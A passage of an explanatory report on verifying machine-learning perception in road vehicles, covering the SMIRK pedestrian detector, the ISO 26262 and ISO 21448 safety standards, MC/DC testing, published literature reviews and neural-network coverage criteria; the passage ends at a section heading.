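# Testing, adversarial defence and safety standards for machine learning in road vehicles

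## What a learned component is and what safety engineers expect of software

Driver assistance and automated driving depend on software that turns camera, radar and lidar signals into a description of the road, including where the lane runs, what is moving and which moving things are people. Developers now mostly use neural networks for camera images. A neural network is a learned component, meaning a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on example data. Car makers show that software is safe using older methods, which engineers developed for programs that people write line by line from a specification. Researchers in software testing, machine learning and safety engineering have asked how far those methods apply to learned components.

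### A pedestrian detector that can brake the car

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*) built SMIRK, a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking, and published it with its safety documentation. The system is small enough to follow from end to end. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary program code calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. If the result is under four seconds, the program passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which checks it for pedestrians. Two further checks follow, one for images unlike the training data and one for physically implausible results, and then the program applies the brakes at full power. At 70 km/h, the highest speed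 SMIRK is meant for, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds. The camera's published geometry implies that an adult at that distance is roughly 20 pixels tall in an image of 752 by 480 pixels.

The detector can either overlook a person, which Borg and colleagues call a missed pedestrian, or mistake something else, such as a traffic cone, for a person and so cause ghost braking.

### How the network produces an answer

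A neural network consists of simple calculating units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes a set of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function f to the sum:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common f keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.3, the sum is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. With a bias of −1, the sum would be −0.2 and the activation zero. The first layer takes its inputs from the pixels, each later layer takes the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the answer.

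SMIRK's detector is a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of networks for finding objects in images. YOLO divides the image into a grid. For each cell, the network proposes rectangles that may enclose an object, each with a confidence score and a class such as "pedestrian". When several rectangles cover the same object, the software uses their overlap to identify and discard duplicates. Someone has to choose the confidence score above which a rectangle counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases false detections.

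A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, starting from more or less arbitrary values. It runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that distance, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is one of many good sets of weights. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training twice on the same data can give different results, and that two networks that behave alike may differ greatly inside.

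A network can do well on its training images by fitting their accidental details. Developers therefore keep some images back as test data, and the network generalises if it also does well on those. Borg and colleagues kept this separation strict. They simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in all, varying walking speed, direction and distance. The development data contained a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. The data for the final independent check contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in training. A good result on this check is evidence that the detector responds to more than the three figures in the development data. The evidence is weakened by the simulated road and daylight, which were much the same throughout.

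*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a model's generalisation error, the gap between its error on training data and on test data, from its operational error, the error rate in actual use. Operational error can be higher than the error measured in testing. One reason is distribution shift: the images in use differ systematically from those in training because, for example, it is snowing, the sun is low or the car is in another country. The network still returns an answer for such images, and Mohseni and colleagues note that it can be wrong with high confidence.

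To limit this, engineers specify an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving function is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small, covering single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h.

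### Hazards, faults and the two main standards

Safety engineers consider harm before they discuss software. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The SMIRK team rated its two hazards in a workshop. A missed pedestrian can easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake, so the team judged controllability to be high. Ghost braking is somewhat less severe, though it can also kill. The driver has practically no chance to counteract it, so neither hazard is clearly more acceptable than the other.

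A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part of the system, and a failure is the loss of the behaviour that the part should provide. If a programmer confuses miles with kilometres in the time-to-collision code, that mistake is the fault, and the resulting failure is that the brakes stay off. A learned component can also have its own kinds of fault, which Salay and colleagues locate in the structure of the network, the learning algorithm or the training set. They argue that it fails in the same way as most software, by giving a wrong output for some input.

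ISO 26262 is one of two standards that together cover the field. It deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) describes it as the automotive derivative of the general industrial standard IEC 61508. Under ISO 26262, developers analyse hazards, set a safety goal for each and carry those goals through to requirements, design, code and tests.

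ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. For example, a detector with no broken parts may overlook a person in a dark coat. Under the standard, developers look for known and unknown scenarios that lead to hazardous behaviour, and change the function until the remaining risk is acceptable.

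ISO 26262 grades its requirements by automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well people can control the outcome. Each safety goal gets an ASIL, and the requirements derived from the goal inherit it. For example, in the edition that Salay and colleagues analysed, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (keeping a reduced function after an error) for software at ASIL C and D. At D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy (a second channel that does the same job).

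Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, while validation checks whether a system that meets them is fit for its purpose, and thus whether the requirements were the right ones. In the SOTIF process, as Borg and colleagues describe it, verification tests known hazardous scenarios and validation searches for unknown ones. Machine-learning practitioners use the term "validation data" differently, for the images on which they compare versions of a model during development.

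### How engineers check ordinary code

Development under ISO 26262 follows the V model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V by refining safety requirements into a software architecture, then unit designs, then code. They work up the right arm by testing the units, then their integration, then the whole software against its safety requirements. Traceability links the two arms by letting an assessor find the requirement that any piece of code serves, and the code and tests for any requirement.

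Much of the checking consists of reading documents. The SMIRK team formally inspected the requirements specification and the data specification. Reviewers first read the document alone, each from an assigned perspective, then met to compare their findings. The lead authors corrected the documents, and the reviewers who had raised each problem confirmed that it was fixed.

The rest is testing. A unit test runs one small piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer. Whatever decides what the right answer is, be it a requirement, a person or another program, is the test oracle. For ordinary code the requirement usually settles the matter. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Simplified to one line, with a for "time to collision is under four seconds" and b for "the detector reports a pedestrian", the program might contain:

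`if (a and b) then brake`

The number of tests this line needs depends on the coverage criterion, which specifies the parts of the program that a set of tests must exercise. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain the usual criteria for aviation software in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The strictest of those below is compulsory for aviation software at the highest level of criticality. Vehicle software uses the same criteria, and as Mohseni and colleagues note, the integrity level determines which of them the unit tests must meet.

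Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. One test with a and b both true is enough here, because the program then evaluates the condition and brakes. The test would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", or had left out the condition and made the car always brake.

Branch coverage, which Hayhurst and colleagues call decision coverage, requires every decision to come out true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Adding a second test with both conditions false achieves this and exposes the car that always brakes. It does not expose the mistaken "or", because "a or b" and "a and b" give the same result when both conditions are true and when both are false.

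Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition independently affects the outcome. Three tests are enough for this line. In the first, both conditions are true, and the line must trigger braking. It must not trigger braking in the second, where only a is false (a pedestrian is in view, but no collision is imminent), or in the third, where only b is false (a collision is imminent, but with something the detector does not report as a pedestrian).

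| Criterion | Values of (a, b) in the tests | Mistakes that these tests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | (true, true) | always brake; "a or b"; a alone; b alone |
| Branch coverage | (true, true), (false, false) | "a or b"; a alone; b alone |
| MC/DC | (true, true), (false, true), (true, false) | none of these four |

MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. With two conditions, that means a minimum of three tests instead of four. Hayhurst and colleagues report that airborne software has contained expressions with 36 or more conditions. Trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, whereas MC/DC needs at least 37 tests.

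Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure and not a way of finding tests, though it is easily mistaken for the latter. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and only then check which code the tests did not exercise. Unexercised code may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the program contains a function nobody asked for. Engineers can draw these conclusions because each line of code is supposed to have a documented reason for being there.

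### No specification of "pedestrian", and no requirement behind a weight

The braking line fits this scheme well, and so does the time-to-collision code. The detector that supplies b does not.

Salay and colleagues, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Some rules are easy to write, such as that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall or, in SMIRK, that they do not fly. But rules like these only exclude things, and a litter bin satisfies both. A definition that admits every pedestrian and nothing else would have to cover people on crutches, behind prams or half hidden by a parked van, all in terms of pixel values. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules cannot fully capture human categories of this sort, which also need examples, and they conclude that the task may be "inherently unspecifiable". This is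 an argument from how people form concepts, not a proof, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the same view from the later literature. It follows that perception is not fully verifiable either, because there is nothing to verify against where the specification has gaps.

Developers have the training set in place of the missing definition. For SMIRK, a pedestrian is in effect whatever resembles the figures in a simulator's catalogue, where all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. The requirements exclude people sitting or lying on the road. A larger collection of real photographs would be far richer, but it would still be finite, and no one could tell from it what the network will do with the next image.

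The SMIRK team did write numerical requirements. Within 50 metres, for example, the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, and within 80 metres it may produce at most one false detection per thousand images. These requirements can be tested, but unlike the one behind the braking line, they permit errors without specifying which ones. A detector could therefore meet the 7% limit while missing nearly everyone in some small group.

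Traceability stops at about the same place. Salay and colleagues concede that it works fairly well at the upper levels. The requirement to "identify pedestrians" traces up to a hazard, and engineers can specify what the data must contain and check that it does. SMIRK's data, for example, must include every viewing angle of an upright pedestrian and distances from 10 to 100 metres. But below the data are the weights, and no weight implements the requirement about viewing angles. Looking for code that the tests never run does not help either, because a single image exercises practically all of the code that multiplies and adds, whatever the weights are. Researchers have therefore proposed separate coverage criteria for networks. If the detector misses a man in a long coat, there is no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find. If the developers add pictures of long coats and retrain, any of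 the weights may change, which makes it hard to reuse what an earlier safety assessment established about the old ones.

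## How the reviews were made and what they found

Research on testing learned components is young. Of the 144 papers that Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) collected for their survey *Machine Learning Testing*, 85% had appeared since 2016. Several groups have reviewed this literature or related work, but a paper that one group excludes may be central for another, so their counts are hard to interpret without knowing how they searched.

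In a systematic review, the reviewers state the search terms and selection rules they follow so that others can repeat the work. A mapping study uses much the same method, but mainly to classify the studies in a field and find gaps in the research. In an ordinary survey, the authors rely more on their own judgement to select studies.

### Finding and selecting the papers

Zhang and colleagues define machine-learning testing as any activity designed to reveal bugs in a machine-learning system, whether in the data, the program that trains the model or the underlying software library. They ran 81 keyword searches up to mid-May 2019, which produced 50 of their 144 papers. The related-work sections of those papers led to another 59. They then emailed the papers' authors, whose replies added 35. Keywords alone would have missed about two thirds of the collection, probably because authors in different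 fields use different words for the same thing. They included papers that discussed the idea of machine-learning testing, proposed a technique for it, or supplied a dataset or a measure, and left out papers on formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a network has some property.

For *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) searched seven databases and got 13,464 hits for January 2015 to September 2020, nearly 12,000 of them from Google Scholar. Many were irrelevant, such as a thesis on neural network design that matched because its declaration page contained the words "I certify". Removing duplicates and obvious mismatches left 1,463 papers, which two reviewers judged independently. They agreed to reject 1,000 and accept 163, then discussed the other 300 and accepted 86 of them. Closer reading and a quality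 score removed some of the accepted papers, and four additions from reference lists brought the total to 217. The technique in each paper had to be usable in transport and help a learned component meet a safety standard, either directly or by improving a property such as robustness.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) discusses 202 papers from 2008 to 2018. Huang and colleagues concede that covering all the related research would be difficult. The survey has no section on how they searched for papers, so their selection is hard to repeat.

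The most recent of these reviews, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), is much narrower and covers only methods in which a coverage criterion guides the testing. Guo, Tao and colleagues first searched four leading software-engineering conferences and three journals by hand and found 44 papers. They took search terms from these papers, which returned 2,920 hits in seven databases. They selected 82 papers from the hits and added seven from reference lists, for a total of 89.

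*Safely Entering the Deep* came out of SMILE, a joint project of the Swedish research institute RISE with AB Volvo, Volvo Cars, QRTech and Semcon. Its first author, Markus Borg, is also the first author of the SMIRK paper. The SMILE team started with 14 papers and found more by snowballing, which means looking through the works a paper cites and the later works that cite it. After four rounds they had 64 papers. The method suits a field without settled vocabulary, but the result depends on the starting set, which the team names as a major threat to the review's validity. Snowballing can also miss groups of researchers who mainly cite each other.

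Two other reviews date from the same period. Zhang and colleagues report that Braiek and Khomh covered 39 papers on detecting defects in machine-learning data and models. Riccio and colleagues published a systematic mapping of machine-learning testing in 2020, but according to Guo and colleagues, coverage-guided testing is only a subtopic in it.

| Review | Papers | Period | What qualified | How the papers are sorted |
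|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safely Entering the Deep* | 64 | mostly 2002–2007 and 2013–2016 | verification, validation or safety analysis of autonomous physical systems that use machine learning | seven kinds of challenge, five kinds of solution |
| Huang and colleagues | 202 | 2008–2018 | work towards safe and trustworthy neural networks | verification; testing; adversarial attack and defence; interpretability |
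| Zhang and colleagues | 144 | 2007 to June 2019 | testing of any machine-learning system, without formal verification | property tested; component tested; step in the testing workflow; application |
| Tambon and colleagues | 217 | January 2015 to September 2020 | techniques that could help certify a system in transport | robustness; uncertainty; explainability; verification; safe reinforcement learning; direct certification |
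| Guo and colleagues | 89 | October 2017 to April 2025 | coverage-guided testing of deep-learning models | coverage analysis; generating test inputs; choosing among test inputs |

Zhang and colleagues sort the same collection of papers in four ways. For example, a paper on testing a driving network's robustness with generated images is listed by property, workflow step and application. The other schemes mostly put each paper in one category.

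### What the SMILE team learned from the literature and from practitioners

The SMILE collection has two peaks. The first, from 2002 to 2007, contains 29 papers, mostly on neural networks in flight controllers that adapt to changes in the aircraft. The second, from 2013 to 2016, contains 25, mostly on cars. The team concluded that car makers could learn from aerospace engineers, who had faced similar safety standards with simpler networks a decade earlier.

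The papers most often raise the challenge of state-space explosion, which means that there are far too many possible inputs to test. The second most common challenge is robustness, meaning correct operation despite invalid inputs or difficult conditions. The other five categories are transparency, requirements specification, test specification, adversarial attacks, and systems engineering, meaning the integration of learned and conventional components. As solutions, nine papers propose probabilistic methods, eight propose formal methods and eight propose control theory. Five cover test case design and four cover guidelines for the development process. None of the proposed solutions addresses systems engineering or requirements specification, which includes the difficulty of specifying what a pedestrian is.

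Alongside the reading, the team held six workshops with engineers from the partner companies. The team used a camera-based detector for animals on the road, similar to the pedestrian detector, as a shared example. The participants wanted it neither to miss an animal nor to trigger braking for one that was not there, even at dusk, in rain or facing the sun. They called this robustness, although in discussion the word often meant little more than "something you can trust".

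Much of the discussion was about data. The participants agreed that training images must match the place where the vehicle will drive and its camera position, and they asked whether a truck can learn from images taken at the height of a car. They also asked how far simulated images could replace real ones. For safety in operation, they favoured a safety cage, a type of runtime monitor. It checks whether each input resembles the training data and, if not, hands control to conventional software without machine learning.

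The team then tested its findings on a wider group with an online questionnaire, open in July and August 2017. Forty-nine practitioners from safety-critical industries answered, including 20 from the automotive industry and 14 from aerospace. Most worked in Europe. Sixteen could build machine-learning solutions themselves or with guidance, 25 had a basic awareness of the subject, and eight knew nothing about it; none claimed to be an expert. Only ten respondents thought their organisation was well prepared for verifying safety-critical machine learning.

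Respondents rated robustness the most important challenge, and 29 of them called it extremely important. Every other challenge had a median rating one step lower, and adversarial attacks seemed slightly less urgent than the rest. Simulated test cases ranked highest among the solutions, with 18 respondents calling them extremely promising and 12 moderately promising. Probabilistic methods, the largest group in the literature, ranked lowest, and process guidelines ranked second lowest.

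The SMILE team took this as a sign that researchers and industry agree more on the problems than on the solutions. The evidence is suggestive at best. The respondents came through the project's own network and LinkedIn groups, so they do not represent the industry, and between seven and 13 of them left each item unrated. The categories also differed between the literature review and the questionnaire. The review's category for test-case design includes, for example, using genetic algorithms to search for difficult situations, whereas the questionnaire offered "simulated test cases". A respondent may have favoured simulation without having a view on such searches. Robustness, the top-ranked challenge, is similarly ambiguous, and the team itself called for a study of what engineers mean by the word.

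Respondents with more machine-learning experience tended to rate transparency (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and state-space explosion (0.54) as more important. The team suggests that non-experts find these two problems hard to grasp. If so, today's engineers, who have had nine more years to work with neural networks, could well rank the problems differently. The preference for simulation and runtime monitoring has lasted at least in Borg's own work, such as SMIRK.

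### Where the reviews disagree

Different selection rules explain some of the disagreements between the reviews. Zhang and colleagues found one paper on testing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Tambon and colleagues found at least 26 papers on reinforcement learning, more than 12% of their collection. Their later end date accounts for part of the gap, but the rest probably comes from the rules. Tambon and colleagues include any technique that makes such a system safer, such as an extra layer that blocks dangerous actions, while Zhang and colleagues include only work on testing.

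The most popular topics also differ between the reviews. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 38.7% of the papers test correctness, 26.8% test robustness or security, and fairness is third at 12%. In Tambon and colleagues' collection, robustness and verification are the most common topics, and fairness is not a category. Fairness matters for loan decisions, which are often used as its test case, but its relevance to certifying a vehicle is less obvious.

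The reviews also disagree on substance, such as the role of adversarial defences in certification. Huang and colleagues divide the trustworthiness of a neural network into certification before use and explanation whenever something unexpected happens. They count verification and testing as certification techniques. They say attacks and defences offer useful insights but cannot certify a network directly, because they do not give clear assurance evidence. Tambon and colleagues treat robustness, including defences against adversarial examples, as one of the main pillars of certification. Under Huang and colleagues' view, a manufacturer that has trained a detector to withstand a known attack and wants to use that as evidence would still have to verify or test the detector.

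The reviews also differ on standards. The SMILE team did not believe in "quick fixes" to ISO 26262 and expected the industry to need new standards. Tambon and colleagues considered ISO 26262 a promising basis for cars. They thought it more realistic in the short term to adapt methods to individual companies' constraints than to aim for uniform safety standards. Both reviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 specifically for AI in road vehicles. ISO 21448 was still in preparation when the SMILE team wrote, and the team did not know its contents. The reviews' reports of missing standards are therefore out of date, and only the underlying technical gaps may still be open.

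One such gap was the lack of complete examples. Only 14 of Tambon and colleagues' 217 papers propose a way to certify a whole system, and these contain few or no detailed case studies. The rest each solve one problem, usually without examining how the solution affects the other problems. For example, training a network to resist attacks may change how well it estimates its own uncertainty. Tambon and colleagues cite work in which specially designed inputs fooled both detectors of unfamiliar images and detectors of adversarial examples. SMIRK's safety documentation, published a year after the review, goes some way towards providing a complete example, but only for a simulated road.

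None of this shows how many papers the reviews have in common. Tambon and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both compare their work with earlier reviews by topic, but they don't count the shared papers. Publication dates put a rough limit on the overlap. Most of Tambon and colleagues' papers come from 2019 and 2020, after the end of Huang and colleagues' period, so fewer than half of them can appear in both reviews. The SMILE collection was complete before the questionnaire went out in July 2017, and Guo and colleagues' period starts in October of that year, so those two can share almost no papers. Where two reviews agree, they may be drawing on the same studies, which would make their agreement weaker support than it looks.

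### The images and networks behind the studies

About three quarters of the papers in Tambon and colleagues' review use neural networks. The datasets they use most are MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR consists of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is far larger, with millions of photographs in thousands of categories, typically processed at 256 by 256 pixels. Tambon and colleagues say MNIST and CIFAR are popular because people can see at a glance what the images show and small networks can learn them with little computation.

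MNIST is convenient, but a method that works on its digits may be too slow or ineffective on a road scene. A SMIRK camera image has about 460 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. The digit also sits alone in the middle of its image, and the network only has to name it, whereas a pedestrian detector must first find the person. Tambon and colleagues consider the relevance of datasets like MNIST to vehicles and aircraft quite limited. Only about a fifth of the datasets in their review relate to driving or aviation. Aviation researchers share a test case in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that is simple enough for formal verification. Tambon and colleagues found no equally widespread dataset for driving.

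Zhang and colleagues list several collections of road images, including KITTI and the Udacity self-driving challenge dataset. But most papers in their review use only one or two datasets, possibly because training and testing models is expensive. Results from a single dataset don't show whether a method works in general or only on those images.

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag images unlike the training data. According to Tambon and colleagues, researchers usually test them by training a network on one dataset, such as MNIST, and measuring how well the detector separates its images from those of a completely different dataset. This is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show much about how they would perform on the road, where the unfamiliar image may be an ordinary street with one odd feature, such as a person carrying a mattress. A safety engineer needs to know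 how often the network makes an unsafe prediction on such an image without raising an alarm, and Tambon and colleagues reported that nobody had yet developed guarantees of that kind.

Zhang and colleagues summarise a study of automated vehicles on real roads, in which Banerjee and colleagues examined 5,328 disengagements, cases where a human driver had to take over. The 144 vehicles came from 12 manufacturers and had driven about 1.1 million miles in automated mode. Banerjee and colleagues traced 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning system. Image classification errors, such as misreading traffic lights and lane markings, were the largest single source, at 44% of the total. Only 42 of the disengagements led to accidents. The figures cover test vehicles before 2020 and depend on manufacturers' reports, but they support the emphasis on perception.

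### Counting papers and judging their quality

A large number of papers on a method shows that researchers are interested in it, but the method may still not work. Finding out whether it works requires judging the studies, which these reviews do only to a limited degree.

Tambon and colleagues checked the quality of papers most thoroughly. Two reviewers read each of 225 papers in full and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven questions. The questions cover whether the aim, context, method and experiment are clear, whether the study has value for researchers or industry, whether the results support the findings, and whether the authors discuss limitations. A paper needed at least seven of the 14 points from each reviewer, plus a point for its relevance to certification. Only 12 papers failed. A paper could pass with no points for its experiment or limitations if it did well on the other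 questions. The score also mostly measures how clearly a paper reports its work, so a well-written study of a defence on MNIST digits would pass easily even if the defence didn't work for pedestrian detection. Tambon and colleagues say that they probably accepted too many papers.

The SMILE team also assessed its papers for scientific rigour and practical relevance, but did not use the scores in its published results. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) set out to assess three things, including reporting quality. Guo and colleagues excluded papers without a clear method for validating the proposed technique. They admitted preprints and short papers only if others had cited them at least ten times, which keeps out weak work but also good work that is too recent to have citations. Zhang and colleagues applied no such filter, and 22.9% of the papers they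 reviewed had not yet been peer reviewed.

Zhang and colleagues and Tambon and colleagues asked the authors whose work they reviewed to check the descriptions of it. This guards against misunderstanding but does not make the descriptions more critical, because few authors will object to a generous summary.

The intuition behind coverage criteria, according to Huang and colleagues, is that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of a network's behaviour, so fewer bugs should remain undetected. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues noted that researchers had not systematically examined how such measures relate to the power of tests to reveal faults. Publications on the subject continued to grow until 2021, when Guo and colleagues record a slight dip, which they connect with increasing doubts about whether existing criteria were reliable. The numbers rose again from 2022 as researchers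 proposed new criteria in response. Guo and colleagues list 25 studies as sources of criteria for feedforward networks, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. Of these, 16 date from 2021 or later, so the older reviews could not have included them. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still name the connection between coverage and the purposes of testing among the open challenges.

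## How neural-network coverage is computed

To compute a neural network's coverage, a tester runs a set of images through it, records the activations of its neurons, and calculates what share of a list of possible activations the images produced. Each coverage criterion uses a different list. No criterion uses the correct answers for the images, so coverage does not depend on whether the network's outputs are correct.

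A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to calculate by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative sums to zero. The test (1, 0), meaning x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The test (1, 1) gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1.

### Counting active neurons

Neuron coverage came first. According to Guo and colleagues, it dates from 2017 and DeepXplore, a system that also generates test images, whose developers compared neurons to the statements of a program. Let aₙ(x) be the activation of neuron n for test x, N the number of neurons, and t a threshold:

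neuron coverage = (number of neurons with aₙ(x) > t for at least one test x) / N

With a threshold of 0, the test (1, 0) activates h₁ and the test (1, 1) activates h₂, so the two tests give 100% neuron coverage.

The tester chooses the threshold, for example 0.5 or 0.75, and this choice strongly affects the measured coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that with a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone reach 100% coverage on ResNet, a widely used image classifier. Measuring coverage takes little extra computation, because the network already computes the activations and the tester only has to compare them with the threshold.

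Neuron coverage is only loosely comparable to statement coverage. A statement that never runs has no effect on the result, but a neuron that outputs 0.4 still passes that value to the next layer, even though it counts as inactive under a threshold of 0.5.

### Ranges from the training data

To distinguish a network's usual behaviour from its rare behaviour, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, run the whole training set through the network once and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation, lowₙ and highₙ. Values between the two make up the neuron's major function region, and values outside it are corner cases. A full statistical distribution for each neuron would be more precise, but they thought it would require too much computation for large networks.

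For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts the corner regions they reach, two for each neuron, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper ones:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × N)

boundary coverage = (neurons above highₙ + neurons below lowₙ) / (2 × N)

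strong activation coverage = (neurons above highₙ) / N

In each case, one test that brings the neuron's output into the range is enough to cover it. Ma and colleagues also propose top-k neuron coverage, the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. It needs no training data and is based on the idea that the most active neurons best indicate what a layer is doing. Top-k neuron patterns is the number of different combinations of these neurons across all layers.

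Suppose both neurons in the example ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and the tester divides this range into four sections. Each neuron takes the values 0 and 1 in the two tests, so it reaches two of its four sections. (The value 1 lies on the edge between two sections and counts for only one of them here.) The right-hand column of the table adds a third test, (3, 0), which gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2.

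| Criterion | Tests (1, 0) and (1, 1) | With (3, 0) added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 25% |
| Strong activation coverage | 0% | 50% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Top-1 neuron patterns | 2 | 2 |

Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% here. Both neurons output zero at some point in training, and ReLU never outputs a negative value, so no test can reach their lower corner regions.

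Multisection coverage also has a ceiling. Each test puts a neuron in at most one section, so a set of tests can reach at most (number of tests) / k. For two tests and four sections the limit is 50%, which the example reaches. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 sections per neuron, so their limit was also 50%. The images reached 22.8% on ResNet-50 and 13.5% on VGG-19, another image classifier. The 22.8% is therefore out of a possible 50%, and does not mean that more than three quarters of the network's normal behaviour remained untested.

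Other settings affect the results just as much. On LeNet-4, a small network for handwritten digits, the standard MNIST test images gave 70.4% multisection coverage with 1,000 sections and 39.7% with 10,000. On the even smaller LeNet-1, boundary coverage fell from 43.3% to 8.7% when Ma and colleagues moved each boundary outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's activations. Top-k patterns can have the opposite problem. On both ImageNet networks, nearly every image counted as new even with k = 1, with 5,000 images producing 4,999 patterns.

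Papers also use the same name for different measures. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, a neuron counts towards multisection coverage only when the tests have reached all its sections, so the two tests in the example would score 0% instead of 50%. They also define boundary coverage by the upper limit alone, a measure that Ma and colleagues call strong activation coverage.

After the pass through the training data, these criteria take little more computation than neuron coverage. Multisection coverage needs the most memory of the percentage measures. With 10,000 sections per neuron and the 94,059 neurons that Ma and colleagues count in ResNet-50, the tester must track about 940 million sections.

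### MC/DC between neighbouring layers

These criteria all measure neurons separately or rank them within a layer. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to capture how one layer affects the next. A neuron in one layer serves as the condition, and a neuron in the next layer serves as the decision that the condition should independently affect.

Sun and colleagues use a neuron's sign because a neuron has no true or false value. The sign is positive if the weighted sum before ReLU is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons if both neurons change sign from one test to the other and no other neuron in the earlier neuron's layer does.

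To see this in the example, add a third neuron in a second layer, h₃ = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂), and compare the tests (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The sum in h₁ changes from 0.5 to −0.5, while the sum in h₂ stays at 0.5. The sum in h₃ changes from 0.5 to −0.5. These tests therefore show that h₁ can switch h₃ by itself. The result for the network is the share of neuron pairs for which such tests exist in the set:

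sign-sign coverage = (neuron pairs covered by some two tests) / (all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers)

The tests so far cover one of the two pairs, so coverage is 50%. Only h₂ and h₃ change sign between the tests (1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.4), so adding these two tests raises coverage to 100%.

A neuron can also change a lot without changing sign, so Sun and colleagues define three further variants:

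| Variant | Earlier neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value | changes value, keeps its sign | keep their signs | changes value, keeps its sign |

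The tester must decide how large a change in value has to be to count. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's sum to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They admit these choices were experimental.

Sign-sign coverage is stricter than neuron coverage. If a neuron changes sign between two tests, one of them must have activated it, so full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage. The reverse does not hold. The test (1, 0) alone activates both neurons in the first layer, because a sum of exactly zero counts as positive here, but showing a sign change requires two tests.

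The number of pairs grows quickly. One network that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, and these 152 neurons form 2,860 pairs between adjacent layers. The tests also have to be compared with each other, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs of tests. To reduce the computation, Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the ten connections with the largest weights for each neuron in the later layer, and got similar coverage. For VGG16, a large image classifier, they paired groups of neurons instead of single neurons and sampled 2,000 of these pairs. Yuan and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their experiments because they found it computationally infeasible on modern networks.

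### Combinations and paths

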